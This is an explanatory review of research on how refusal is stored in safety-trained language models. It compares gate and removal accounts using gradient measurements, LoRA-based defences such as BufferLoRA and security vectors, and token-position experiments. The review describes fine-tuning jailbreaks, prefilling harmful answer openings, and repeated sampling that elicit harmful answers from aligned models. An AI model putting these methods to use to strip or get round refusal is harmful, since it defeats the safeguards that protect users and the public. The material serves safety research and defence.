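# What vanishing gradients on harmful data reveal about how refusal is stored

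## How models are trained to refuse, and two accounts of what that training changes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to act as an assistant, which includes declining requests for help with malware, weapons or fraud. The network itself learns to refuse, separately from any outside filter that screens its answers. A short further round of training can remove this refusal, which raises the question of what the safety training changed. It may have left the harmful abilities intact and added a small learned switch that blocks them, or it may have damaged or erased those abilities, which the later training then restored.

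### From predicting text to refusing requests

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) bases its mathematical treatment of refusal on this fact. The first words of an answer matter unusually much because everything later depends on them. An answer that opens with "I" will probably become "I cannot help with that", and one that opens with "Sure" probably won't. *GradShield* (2026) uses the difference between the model's scores for those two tokens as a rough gauge of how close the model is to complying.

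Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released the data and the intermediate versions of the model along with the finished product. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe, pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a further 100 billion tokens concentrated on code, mathematics and general knowledge. The outcome of this stage is a base model. It has picked up grammar, facts, programming and chemistry, and much of that knowledge serves harmful requests as well as harmless ones. It has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone of declining them. (The line is a little blurred in practice: the Olmo team put some instruction data into the last part of base training on purpose.)

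Models then learn to refuse in two ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate the answers they want for a set of prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual mixture, which pairs ordinary prompts with helpful answers and toxic prompts with safe refusals, and says that about 5 percent refusals is often enough. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model fits this pattern, with safety datasets supplying 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts in its supervised stage, or about 4 percent.

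Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to score answers as people would, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a scoring model. For a harmful request, the preferred answer refuses and the rejected one complies. Olmo 3 Think's preference training used 200,000 prompts, 11,881 of them from safety datasets. An aligned model is one that has had such training and refuses harmful requests.

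### Loss, gradients and fine-tuning

All of these stages change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. To know which way to change them, training needs a measure of error, the loss. For supervised examples it is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the target answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each token adds a penalty to the loss, which is large if the model gave that token a low probability and close to zero if the probability was near 1. If the target answer to a harmful request begins with "Sure", an aligned model that gives this token a probability of 1 percent has a loss of about 4.6 on it, while a model that gives it 95 percent has a loss of about 0.05.

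The gradient determines the direction and size of the weight change made for a training example. Training computes it from the loss and moves the weights a small step to reduce the loss. The gradient has one component for every weight, and its length, the square root of the sum of the squared components, is the gradient norm. In the example above, the push on the model's raw score for "Sure" is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that word. That difference is 0.99 for the aligned model and 0.05 for the other. A gradient saturates in this way when the model already fits the example, so training on it changes almost nothing.

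The average gradient can be near zero even when the loss is well above zero. Suppose half of all compliant answers begin with "Sure" and half with "Here". A model that gives each a 50 percent probability has the lowest possible average loss on the first word, but each example still produces a gradient that favors its own opening. These gradients cancel only when averaged, so a measurement will be near zero if the researcher averaged the gradients before taking the norm, but not if they took the norm of each gradient first.

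Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller dataset. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, use the term only for training with smaller steps than in pretraining, often by a factor of ten to a thousand. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that needs fewer resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 numbers and add their product to the original. Removing the added weights restores the earlier model exactly, so a researcher can add or remove a trained behaviour as needed.

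The last tool compares two models rather than a model and a target. KL divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities $P$ differ from another's, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If an aligned model opens its reply with "I" 95 percent of the time and "Sure" 5 percent, while the base model does so 20 and 80 percent of the time, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model is about 1.34. The divergence is zero where the two models give every token the same probability. RLHF adds KL divergence to the objective as a penalty, so that the model does not drift too far from its starting point during training. Researchers also compute it token by token along an answer to see where safety training changed the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens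 Deep* (2024) used this method to identify shallow alignment, which is safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens.

### The gate account and the removal account

These objectives don't determine what happens to a harmful ability when a model learns to refuse, because the loss depends only on the model's output probabilities. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. A model that cannot write malware and one that can but declines may produce identical refusals.

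On the gate account, refusal is a small change that controls whether the model uses abilities it still has. In an early version of this idea, Jain and colleagues call the change a "wrapper", a minimal transformation on top of an existing ability, and call it "reviving" the ability when removing the wrapper restores it. One of their set-ups starts with a network that counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. They fine-tune it to count *b* instead, using strings that always contain exactly five more *b*s than *a*s. The network can get every training example right by counting *a* as before and adding five, so it could seem to have lost the old ability while still relying on it for every answer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, applies the same idea to chat models and describes alignment after pretraining as "a shallow control on top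 of a deep model".

There is good general reason to expect something like this, because training changes weights only as far as needed to reduce the loss. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, the loss on refusal examples is small, the gradient fades, and whatever lies behind the refusal stays as it was. The KL penalty also limits change because it penalizes every further departure from the starting model.

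The removal account holds that safety training erases or rewrites the harmful abilities themselves. Jain and colleagues list it as one of three possibilities, alongside the wrapper and a third in which fine-tuning strengthens another ability, which then dominates. The third leaves the harmful ability in place, so it is closer to the gate account. The argument for removal is that the same weights serve many purposes, so a change made for one can spoil another. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) explains that the gradient of a safety objective may have components along weight directions that abilities from pretraining also depend on, so a step towards safer behaviour disturbs those abilities too. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) says that pushing a model towards human-written refusals to which it assigned low probability caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier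 learning under new training, and that the developers switched to refusals the model had generated itself. Because such forgetting is indiscriminate, it shows that refusal training can destroy abilities, but not that it singles out the harmful ones.

Developers can also aim for removal directly. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes unlearning as an attempt to erase knowledge of particular training data so that the model behaves as if it had never seen them. Ordinary refusal training has no such aim, and few researchers defend a pure removal account of it. Weaker versions are more plausible, such as that safety training might degrade a harmful ability without deleting it, or rearrange the weights that support it. Orgad and colleagues hold the mixed view that safety training builds a refusal gate and leaves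 the underlying capabilities alone, but also reorganises the weights on which harmful answers depend.

The gate account, for its part, bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

- **Retention:** the aligned model still has the harmful ability.
- **Easy release:** a small change is enough to bring the ability back into use.
- **Localisation:** the change that safety training made sits in few places in the network.

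A model could retain an ability behind a refusal that is very hard to undo, which is roughly what a developer of robust safeguards would like to build. Refusal could be easy to undo even if safety training changed every weight, provided each change was slight and a slight change back reversed it. And training could alter only a few weights but change the ability itself instead of blocking access to it, if those weights held the ability. Existing explanations tend to support one claim at a time. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several. One is that alignment occupies sparse regions of the weights, which concerns where the change is. Another is that models spring back towards their pretrained state because pretraining used so much more data, which concerns how easily refusal is undone and implies nothing about location. A "small" change can mean few training examples,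 few steps or a short distance moved by the weights, and a change can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

### What each account predicts

The table gives each account in its plain form.

| Evidence | Gate account | Removal account |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on harmful data | Large in the aligned model, chiefly at the opening tokens; near zero soon after refusal goes, even on topics absent from the training | Large throughout the answer; they shrink gradually as training reteaches the content |
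| Token position | Once the opening words comply, a competent harmful answer follows | The answer stays poor however it opens |
| Speed of loss | A few examples or steps undo refusal | Competent harmful answers return about as slowly as a new skill |
| Internal structure | A few weights, layers or patterns of activity control refusal, and the machinery for harmful content is intact | The machinery for harmful content is missing or altered |
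| Relearning after unlearning | Unlearning only suppressed the ability, so training on a fraction of the lost material brings back the rest | Only what the new training teaches comes back |

Several of these predictions overlap. Any model that trains long enough on harmful data will end up fitting them, so both accounts predict a near-zero gradient at the end. Distinguishing the accounts requires knowing how much training the model needed and whether the gradient also fell on topics the training didn't cover. Fast relearning is ambiguous too. A model that has lost a particular recipe but still knows chemistry and can follow instructions may relearn it quickly, which from outside looks much like a switch flipping back. Relearning experiments therefore need a comparison with a model that never had the ability, to establish what counts as fast.

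Evidence about internal structure can mislead in both directions, since a deletion may be local and a gate may be spread across the model. Tests that supply the first few words of a harmful answer are more informative when they succeed than when they fail. If the model then writes a detailed and correct answer with no change to its weights, it had the ability, at least for that request. A failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a gate could act at every token and stop the answer halfway. Even a clear success doesn't show whether the change made by safety training is localised, or how much better the answer would have been before that training. Judging the gate account therefore requires several kinds of results, each matched to the claim it can test.

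### Two effects called vanishing gradients

Two findings in this literature have nearly the same name. One is the saturated gradient on harmful data, which *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studies in jailbroken models, meaning aligned models that have lost their refusals through further training. The other is the zero gradient beyond what Young calls the harm horizon, the token position by which the harmfulness of the whole answer is settled.

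The saturated gradient arises when a jailbroken model trains on harmful data. It is near zero because the model already produces such answers and has little left to learn from them. The zero gradient beyond the harm horizon has a different cause. During safety training, the gradient is zero on the later tokens of an answer because the choice of those tokens cannot change how harmful the answer is judged to be. This is true whether or not the model has learned anything about them.

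The older vanishing-gradient problem of deep networks, in which the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many layers, is also a different effect. In the dispute, saturation is evidence about retention and easy release, subject to the overlap described above. The harm-horizon result offers a reason why safety training would leave most of an answer untouched, and therefore why a gate, if there is one, would act at the start.

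## Gradient measurements on aligned and jailbroken models

A model with only two possible opening words is enough to show why the gradient on harmful data falls once refusal is gone. (Harmful data here means harmful requests paired with answers that comply.) A language model first computes a raw score for every token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

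$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Under the cross-entropy loss, the gradient on each logit works out as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

where $y$ is the target token and the last term is 1 for that token and 0 for every other. The gradient on a logit is just the error in the predicted probability.

Suppose again that an aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.99. On a harmful example whose target is "Sure", the loss is about 4.6 and the gradient on the logit for "Sure" has size 0.99. If further training swaps the two probabilities, the loss and the size of the gradient both fall to about 0.01.

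The two models differ less than those figures suggest. The logit for "Sure" is 4.6 below the logit for "I" in the aligned model and 4.6 above it in the jailbroken model, so a shift of 9.2 in the difference between the logits separates near-certain refusal from near-certain compliance. The gradient is still 0.5 midway through that shift, when the two words are equally likely, and becomes small only after the model has begun to comply.

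Training changes weights, though, and logits only through them. By the chain rule, the gradient on the weights $\theta$ for a whole answer is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_t J_t^{\top}\left(P_t - e_{y_t}\right)$$

$P_t$ is the list of probabilities at position $t$, $e_{y_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the target token and 0 elsewhere, and $J_t$ records how much each logit at that position changes when each weight changes. This gradient can be near zero because the prediction errors are small, which is called saturation. It can also be near zero because the logits hardly respond to small changes in the weights, even when the errors are large, or because the contributions of different tokens cancel. A small gradient alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

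### Loss and gradient scores in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct

Ham and colleagues, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, compared aligned and jailbroken versions of Meta's LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They jailbroke the model by training a LoRA module on harmful data from the LAT dataset. They then tested both versions on harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails and harmless ones from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

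They began by plotting loss landscapes, which involves picking two random directions in the space of all weights, moving the model various distances along each, and plotting the loss at every point. On BeaverTails, the jailbroken model was already near the bottom of its landscape, while the aligned model had a higher loss and plenty of room to reduce it. On GSM8K, both models still had room to improve. The shape of these surfaces deserves little weight, because a random plane through a space of eight billion dimensions leaves out nearly every direction that training could take. The loss at each model's actual weights is more useful because it doesn't depend on the choice of plane. By that measure, the jailbroken model already fitted harmful answers from a dataset it had not trained on.

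A low loss on harmful data doesn't establish that the part of the gradient that erodes safety has shrunk. To measure that part, Ham and colleagues defined a Safety Gradient Score for each layer $l$ of the network:

$$S^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{g_i^l \cdot v^l}{\lVert v^l \rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

The vector $g_i^l$ is the gradient for example $i$ in that layer, and $v^l$ is a "safety direction" derived from the LoRA weights produced by safety-aligning the model. Dividing by the length of $v^l$ leaves the component of the gradient along that direction. The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ only prevents division by zero. The score was computed for layers 0 to 15, averaging over 1,000 samples from each dataset.

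The aligned model had negative scores across these layers on both datasets, which Ham and colleagues interpret as a push away from safety. The jailbroken model's scores were near zero on both. The aligned model's negative score on mathematics, though surprising, is consistent with fine-tuning results. A classifier judged 19.2 percent of the aligned model's answers to BeaverTails test requests harmful before fine-tuning, and about 33 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K with no harmful examples.

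Ham and colleagues also checked that the jailbroken model could still learn mathematics. In layers 15 and above, its gradient norms on GSM8K were close to those of the aligned model. They projected the jailbroken model's gradient onto the direction of the aligned model's gradient, and its magnitude hardly changed. The two gradients therefore pointed in much the same direction, so jailbreaking had left the training signal for this harmless task in place.

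This evidence has two gaps. Ham and colleagues give gradient norms only for harmless data, so the claim that gradients shrink on harmful data depends on the loss and the projected score. They also chose layers 0 to 15 because the contrast was clearest there, which makes it look stronger than it would over the whole network. They say this boundary is specific to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. For other models, including Gemma2-9B, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA2-13B-Chat, they measured how harmful the models became and how well they learned the user's task, but not gradient scores.

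### What a near-zero score can mean

The sign of the score depends on whether $g$ is the loss gradient or the weight update. A loss gradient points towards higher loss, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose the safety direction is (1, 0) and a harmful example has a loss gradient of (2, 1). A training step moves the weights along (−2, −1), away from safety. The dot product of the safety direction with the loss gradient is +2, and with the update it is −2. A negative score therefore means a loss of safety only if $g$ is the update. Ham and colleagues call $g$ "the gradient" without specifying which they mean, and use the same word in their conference slides. They must mean the update, because negative scores for the loss gradient would imply that training on harmful data makes the model safer, whereas in their experiments training on purely harmful data raised the share of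 harmful answers to 81.0 percent. The near-zero result is the same under either convention.

A near-zero score is still weaker evidence than a near-zero gradient. The formula averages signed numbers, so examples with opposite effects can cancel, as they do in an averaged gradient.

Gradients can also be large and lie at right angles to the safety direction. In spaces with many dimensions, unrelated directions are usually almost at right angles. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/4,096. Any irrelevant direction would therefore give a score close to zero, so the aligned model's consistently negative scores are more surprising than the near-zero scores.

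Something of this kind seems to have happened with the mathematics data. The jailbroken model had not converged on GSM8K, and its later layers still had sizeable gradients, yet its score was near zero there too. Saturation on harmful answers cannot explain a low score on mathematics problems that the model has not yet learned. More likely, the mathematics gradients no longer had much of a component along the safety direction. The comparison between norms and scores is indirect, because the norms come from layers 15 and above and the scores from layers 0 to 15. Saturation is a much better explanation for BeaverTails, where the loss was low, although cancellation and orthogonality may also contribute. No model can predict the exact wording of an unfamiliar answer, so some error, and therefore some gradient, must remain on individual examples.

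The score also predicts the outcome of training rather poorly, since it is measured at the start and misses whatever a defence does later. Ham and colleagues computed it for two earlier defences, SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the user's data, and AsFT, which penalises updates that stray from a safety direction. Both had negative scores, much like ordinary fine-tuning. Yet when a tenth of the user's data was harmful, 19.6 percent of answers were harmful after training with SafeInstruct and 26.7 percent with AsFT, compared with 75.2 percent with no defence.

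### Small gradients in a model that still refuses

A model that still refuses harmful requests can also have small gradients on harmful data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Antibody* by changing the other factor in the chain rule, the sensitivity of the model's output to its weights.

Their method works during safety training, before any user supplies data. Alongside the usual loss on refusals, it reduces a quantity they call sharpness:

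$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert\phi - \theta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful data, and the second term is the lowest value that loss reaches within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Sharpness is therefore the most that an attacker could reduce the harmful loss by moving the weights at most $\rho$. When $\rho$ is small, this reduction is about $\rho$ times the gradient norm, so lowering the sharpness amounts to shrinking the harmful gradient. The refusal loss keeps the model refusing, which keeps the harmful loss high, so the model ends up in a region where the harmful loss is high and nearly flat.

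The two-word model can reproduce the effect. Suppose that raising a certain weight by 1 raises the logit for "Sure" by $k$ and does not change the other logit. In the aligned model, the gradient on that weight has size $0.99k$, which is 0.99 when $k = 1$ and 0.0099 when $k = 0.01$. The smaller gradient is almost the same size as the jailbroken model's gradient with $k = 1$, but the aligned model with $k = 0.01$ still refuses 99 times in 100, and its loss on "Sure" is still 4.6.

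Just before fine-tuning on user data, Nguyen and colleagues measured each example's gradient norm separately, which avoids the cancellation problem. After their alignment method, harmful examples had clearly smaller gradients than after standard alignment, and smaller gradients than harmless examples. After standard alignment, gradients on harmful examples remained large compared with those on harmless ones.

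| Model | Reply to a harmful request | Loss on a compliant answer | Gradient on harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard aligned model | Refuses | High | Large |
| Jailbroken model | Complies | Low | Small, because the errors are small |
| Model aligned for flatness | Refuses | High | Small, because the output barely responds to the weights |

The last column alone is not enough to tell the jailbroken model from the flat one. They can be distinguished by their loss or by their answers to a harmful question. Ham and colleagues report a low loss and a high rate of harmful answers for their jailbroken model, so its small gradients on harmful data are mainly due to saturation.

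The two kinds of small gradient also have different effects as training continues. A saturated model has nothing left to learn from the harmful data, but in a flat model the small steps add up. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 20 passes on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Flatness alone cut the share of harmful answers from 23.94 percent to 13.02 percent, which left the model far from immune. They brought the share down to 1.24 percent by adding a rule that gives suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning, and extra refusal training that keeps this rule effective when the model starts to drift.

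The build-up is clearer in Booster, an older defence that uses the same sharpness term at a constant strength and does nothing during fine-tuning. With a fifth of the fine-tuning data harmful, Nguyen and colleagues found that 1.62 percent of answers were harmful after fine-tuning on 500 examples, 9.06 percent after 1,000 and 44.49 percent after 2,500. Large steps can also defeat flatness by moving the weights out of the flat region. Even the full *Antibody* method began to fail at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, ten times the default. Nguyen and colleagues' slides describe the goal of the alignment stage as a model that needs more training steps to become harmful, which is a fair description of what flatness can do. Other training-resistant models raise the same issue and belong in the discussion of attempts to make refusal last.

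### Jailbreaking a model temporarily to protect it

Saturation had a practical use before Ham and colleagues measured it. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can remove refusal. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed making the model harmful on purpose while it trains on the customer's data. They reasoned that a model that makes few errors on an example has a small gradient and learns little from it.

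They did this with a LoRA module they called a security vector. First they froze Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained the module on 100 harmful dialogues until the combined model gave harmful answers. They then alternated between updating the module and updating the model, so that the module would keep working as the model's weights changed. During fine-tuning, they kept the module on but frozen and trained only the model's own weights. Afterwards they switched the module off.

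Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo grade answers to harmful requests on a five-point scale and calculated the share that received the worst grade. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples raised this share from 0 to 23 percent, and fine-tuning on 1,000 raised it to 55 percent. With the security vector active during training, it was 0 percent in both cases. The 1,000 examples did not overlap with the 100 used to train the security vector, although both sets came from the same collection, assembled by the AI company Anthropic.

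The security vector blocked little besides compliance with harmful requests. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model on invented profiles of people mixed with harmful examples, it learned to recite the profiles perfectly. In another test, they used ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful but instructed the model to be an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". The model trained with the security vector adopted the name but still refused harmful requests. The protection weakened when they fine-tuned at five times the learning rate used to make the vector, and returned when they made a new vector at the higher rate.

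Ham and colleagues' version uses two modules during fine-tuning. A frozen BufferLoRA, trained once on 5,000 harmful examples, keeps the model jailbroken while a second module learns from the user's data. They then discard the BufferLoRA. In their standard test, the user's data contained 1,000 examples, 10 percent of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K. Without the BufferLoRA, 75.2 percent of the final model's answers to harmful requests were harmful. With the BufferLoRA alone, 18.0 percent were, about the same as the original model's 19.2 percent. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 68.4 to 75.4 percent. When the user's data were entirely harmless, the BufferLoRA reduced harmful answers from 32.6 to 17.8 percent.

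They also train a third module, ReinforceLoRA, to produce refusals while the model is jailbroken, and merge it in at the end. The full method reduces harmful answers to 8.4 percent. That last reduction comes from extra safety training and provides little evidence about saturation, so the relevant result is the fall from 75.2 to 18.0 percent.

If saturation is what protects the model, a BufferLoRA that fails to jailbreak it should give little protection. Ham and colleagues tested this by varying the number of examples behind each module:

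| Training examples | Harmful answers with BufferLoRA attached | Harmful answers from the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.8% | 20.8% |
| 500 | 84.1% | 11.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.0% | 10.3% |
| 3,000 | 86.8% | 9.2% |
| 5,000 | 88.2% | 8.4% |

With 100 examples, the BufferLoRA hardly jailbroke the model. The final model was then about as harmful as one trained without a BufferLoRA, which gave 21.8 percent harmful answers when Ham and colleagues merged in ReinforceLoRA in the same way. The comparison isn't clean, because they shrank ReinforceLoRA's training set along with BufferLoRA's. Still, protection improved sharply at the training-set size where the jailbreak began to work. Zhou and colleagues jailbroke a model with 100 examples, but they trained for 30 passes, against three in Ham and colleagues' default set-up, so the number of examples needed depends partly on how hard one trains on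 them.

### The same principle with prompts and steering

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to traits unrelated to refusal, without adding weights. They put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait in the training data, then left it out after training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals. They propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour. When they repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, the probability of capitalised English answers rose quickly during training, while that of ordinary Spanish answers soon levelled off.

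Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a parallel paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training left less of it afterwards. The BufferLoRA results show the same pattern.

Preventative steering, another method from 2025, adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity during fine-tuning to push the model towards the unwanted trait, then removes the vector before use. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared it with prompting and with their own frozen LoRA modules across nine set-ups. In one, they wanted a model to learn to write in capitals from data that also contained hate speech. The safety-trained model refused to produce hate speech even when the prompt asked for it, so the prompt could not make the data less surprising and failed to stop the model from learning hate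 speech. A LoRA module trained to produce hate speech did stop the model from learning it.

Riché and colleagues also ran a control that the refusal experiments lack. They replaced the trained module with a random one of the same overall size, and the model picked up the unwanted trait about as much as in ordinary fine-tuning, so attaching frozen weights is not enough to protect a model. In most set-ups, the trained module also lowered the loss at the start of fine-tuning, as saturation requires.

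Saturation may not be the whole mechanism, because a model can also learn a trait and express it only under conditions like those in training. Tan and colleagues could still bring out suppressed traits fairly easily with certain prompts. Riché and colleagues found that a module trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, which may mean the model had tied what it learned to the module's presence. Part of the drop from 75.2 to 18.0 percent could therefore come from harmful learning that depended on the BufferLoRA and stopped working once it was removed. Discarding a module does remove a trigger more thoroughly than leaving out a prompt. When Riché and colleagues searched for prompts that revived the suppressed behaviour, they found far fewer after training with a basic frozen module than after inoculation prompting.

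### Whether saturation shows that the ability was there all along

Since any learned task saturates, a near-zero gradient can't show that the harmful ability predated the jailbreak, as the gate account holds.

Riché and colleagues tested an ability that was certainly new to the model. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on French answers written in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. Before training, the model could not use this cipher when instructed to. They used about 48,000 examples to teach the cipher to a separate module, then froze the module and attached it while training the model on the enciphered French. The model learned French without reliably learning the cipher. A removable module can therefore stop a model from learning a skill it never had, so the success of BufferLoRA and security vectors is not evidence that jailbreaking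 released an existing skill.

Tan and colleagues obtained a similar result with a learned association. They trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob", and then used that sentence as an inoculation prompt against Spanish. The prompt worked about as well as one that asked for Spanish outright. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

The stronger evidence for retention is how little training the jailbreak needed and how far it carried over to other data. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, training on 500 examples raised the share of harmful answers to 84.1 percent, and training on 5,000 added only about four points. In the cipher experiment, ordinary training on 5,000 examples left the quality of the decoded French close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality reached about 0.05 with 15,000 examples and passed 0.20 with 50,000. The comparison is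 loose because a cipher is an unusually awkward skill and the models and measures differ. Still, the jailbreak's early jump and long plateau are what one would expect if training released something already present, while the slow improvement on the cipher fits learning a new skill.

Strengthening refusal beforehand didn't make the jailbreak noticeably harder either. Ham and colleagues tested two versions of the Llama model that had received additional adversarial safety training. After fine-tuning on the same 5,000 examples, they gave harmful answers 87.6 and 87.3 percent of the time. This result is evidence about easy release more than about retention. It suggests that a developer can add safety training without adding much resistance to this kind of fine-tuning.

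The transfer between datasets is stronger evidence. Ham and colleagues trained BufferLoRA on four different harmful datasets and tested each version on BeaverTails requests. The version trained on BeaverTails gave harmful answers 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 88.0 percent for the version trained on LAT and 80.8 and 82.4 percent for the other two. If the module had mainly been supplying harmful content, the BeaverTails version should have had a clear advantage on these requests, but it had none. The more likely explanation is practice at complying, which all four versions had in common.

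That supports retention, but the requests used limit how much it shows. One BeaverTails request is for a way to insult someone's appearance without using hurtful language. Any fluent model can answer that once it stops refusing, and a few hundred examples could hardly have taught it the necessary English. The datasets may also cover many of the same topics. The classifier labelled answers only by whether they were harmful, not by whether they were correct or would work. A high rate of harmful answers therefore doesn't show how much specialised knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, the aligned model already had.

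## Token-position experiments: how much refusal depends on the first words of an answer

A gradient score for a whole answer can't show where in the answer refusal training took effect. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind measured this token by token in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They tested Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which are old models now, but most later work on the question starts from these experiments.

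### How one token can make a whole answer unlikely

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of everything after it:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose an answer has 50 tokens. A base model gives the first token, "Sure", a probability of 0.8, and gives each of the other 49 a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. The remainder has a probability of $0.9^{49}$, about 0.0057, and the whole answer about 0.0046. Both figures are small because they are for one exact wording. Now suppose safety training cuts the probability of "Sure" to 0.0001 and changes nothing else. The whole answer becomes 8,000 times less likely, but if the answer begins with "Sure", the remainder still has a probability of 0.0057.

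Training could reach the same total by making each of the 50 tokens about 1.2 times less likely, so that the probability of each later token falls from 0.9 to about 0.75. The two models would then be equally unlikely to write this answer from scratch. But given the first five tokens, the first model would be as likely to finish the answer as the base model, while the second would still be over 3,000 times less likely. Counting harmful answers therefore can't distinguish the two models, so a researcher has to examine the later tokens or supply the opening.

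### Refusal openings and harmful openings

Qi and colleagues did both, using HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade. The aligned Llama model began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7 percent of its answers with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then started the base models' answers with phrases like these and let the models continue.

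| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such words, so a developer could make them look almost as safe as the aligned models by changing only the first few tokens of their answers. This doesn't show that safety training works the same way.

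Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to a set of instructions. They then fed these answers to aligned and base models and computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

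That is evidence against the removal account, under which the two models should differ most when the answer reaches its substance. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because most words in any answer are ordinary English. If safety training had erased one crucial quantity or ingredient, the divergence would rise at only a few tokens, whose positions would vary between answers, and averaging could hide the rise. The comparison also doesn't isolate safety training, because it includes every difference between a chat model and its base model, such as the effects of instruction-following training.

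Supplying the opening of a harmful answer tests more directly whether the aligned Llama model can answer harmful requests. Unaided, it produced almost no harmful answers. When given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced one 42.1 percent of the time, rising to 51.5 percent with 10 tokens, 56.1 percent with 20 and 57.0 percent with 40. Five tokens carry hardly any technical content and the model's weights were unchanged, so the aligned model could already answer a large share of these requests.

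The rate also levels off well short of 100 percent. Some of the remaining answers may have turned into refusals partway through, and others may have been too vague or incompetent for the worst grade. The base model reached only 68.6 percent with no opening supplied, so part of the shortfall probably comes from the base model's own lack of skill or willingness to answer properly. A base model given the same harmful openings would be the right comparison for judging how much refusal survives past the first words.

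If refusal depends on the first words of an answer, it should also sometimes fail by chance. When Qi and colleagues sampled many answers to each request under varied settings and scored only the most harmful one, the Llama model gave a harmful answer to 54.9 percent of requests.

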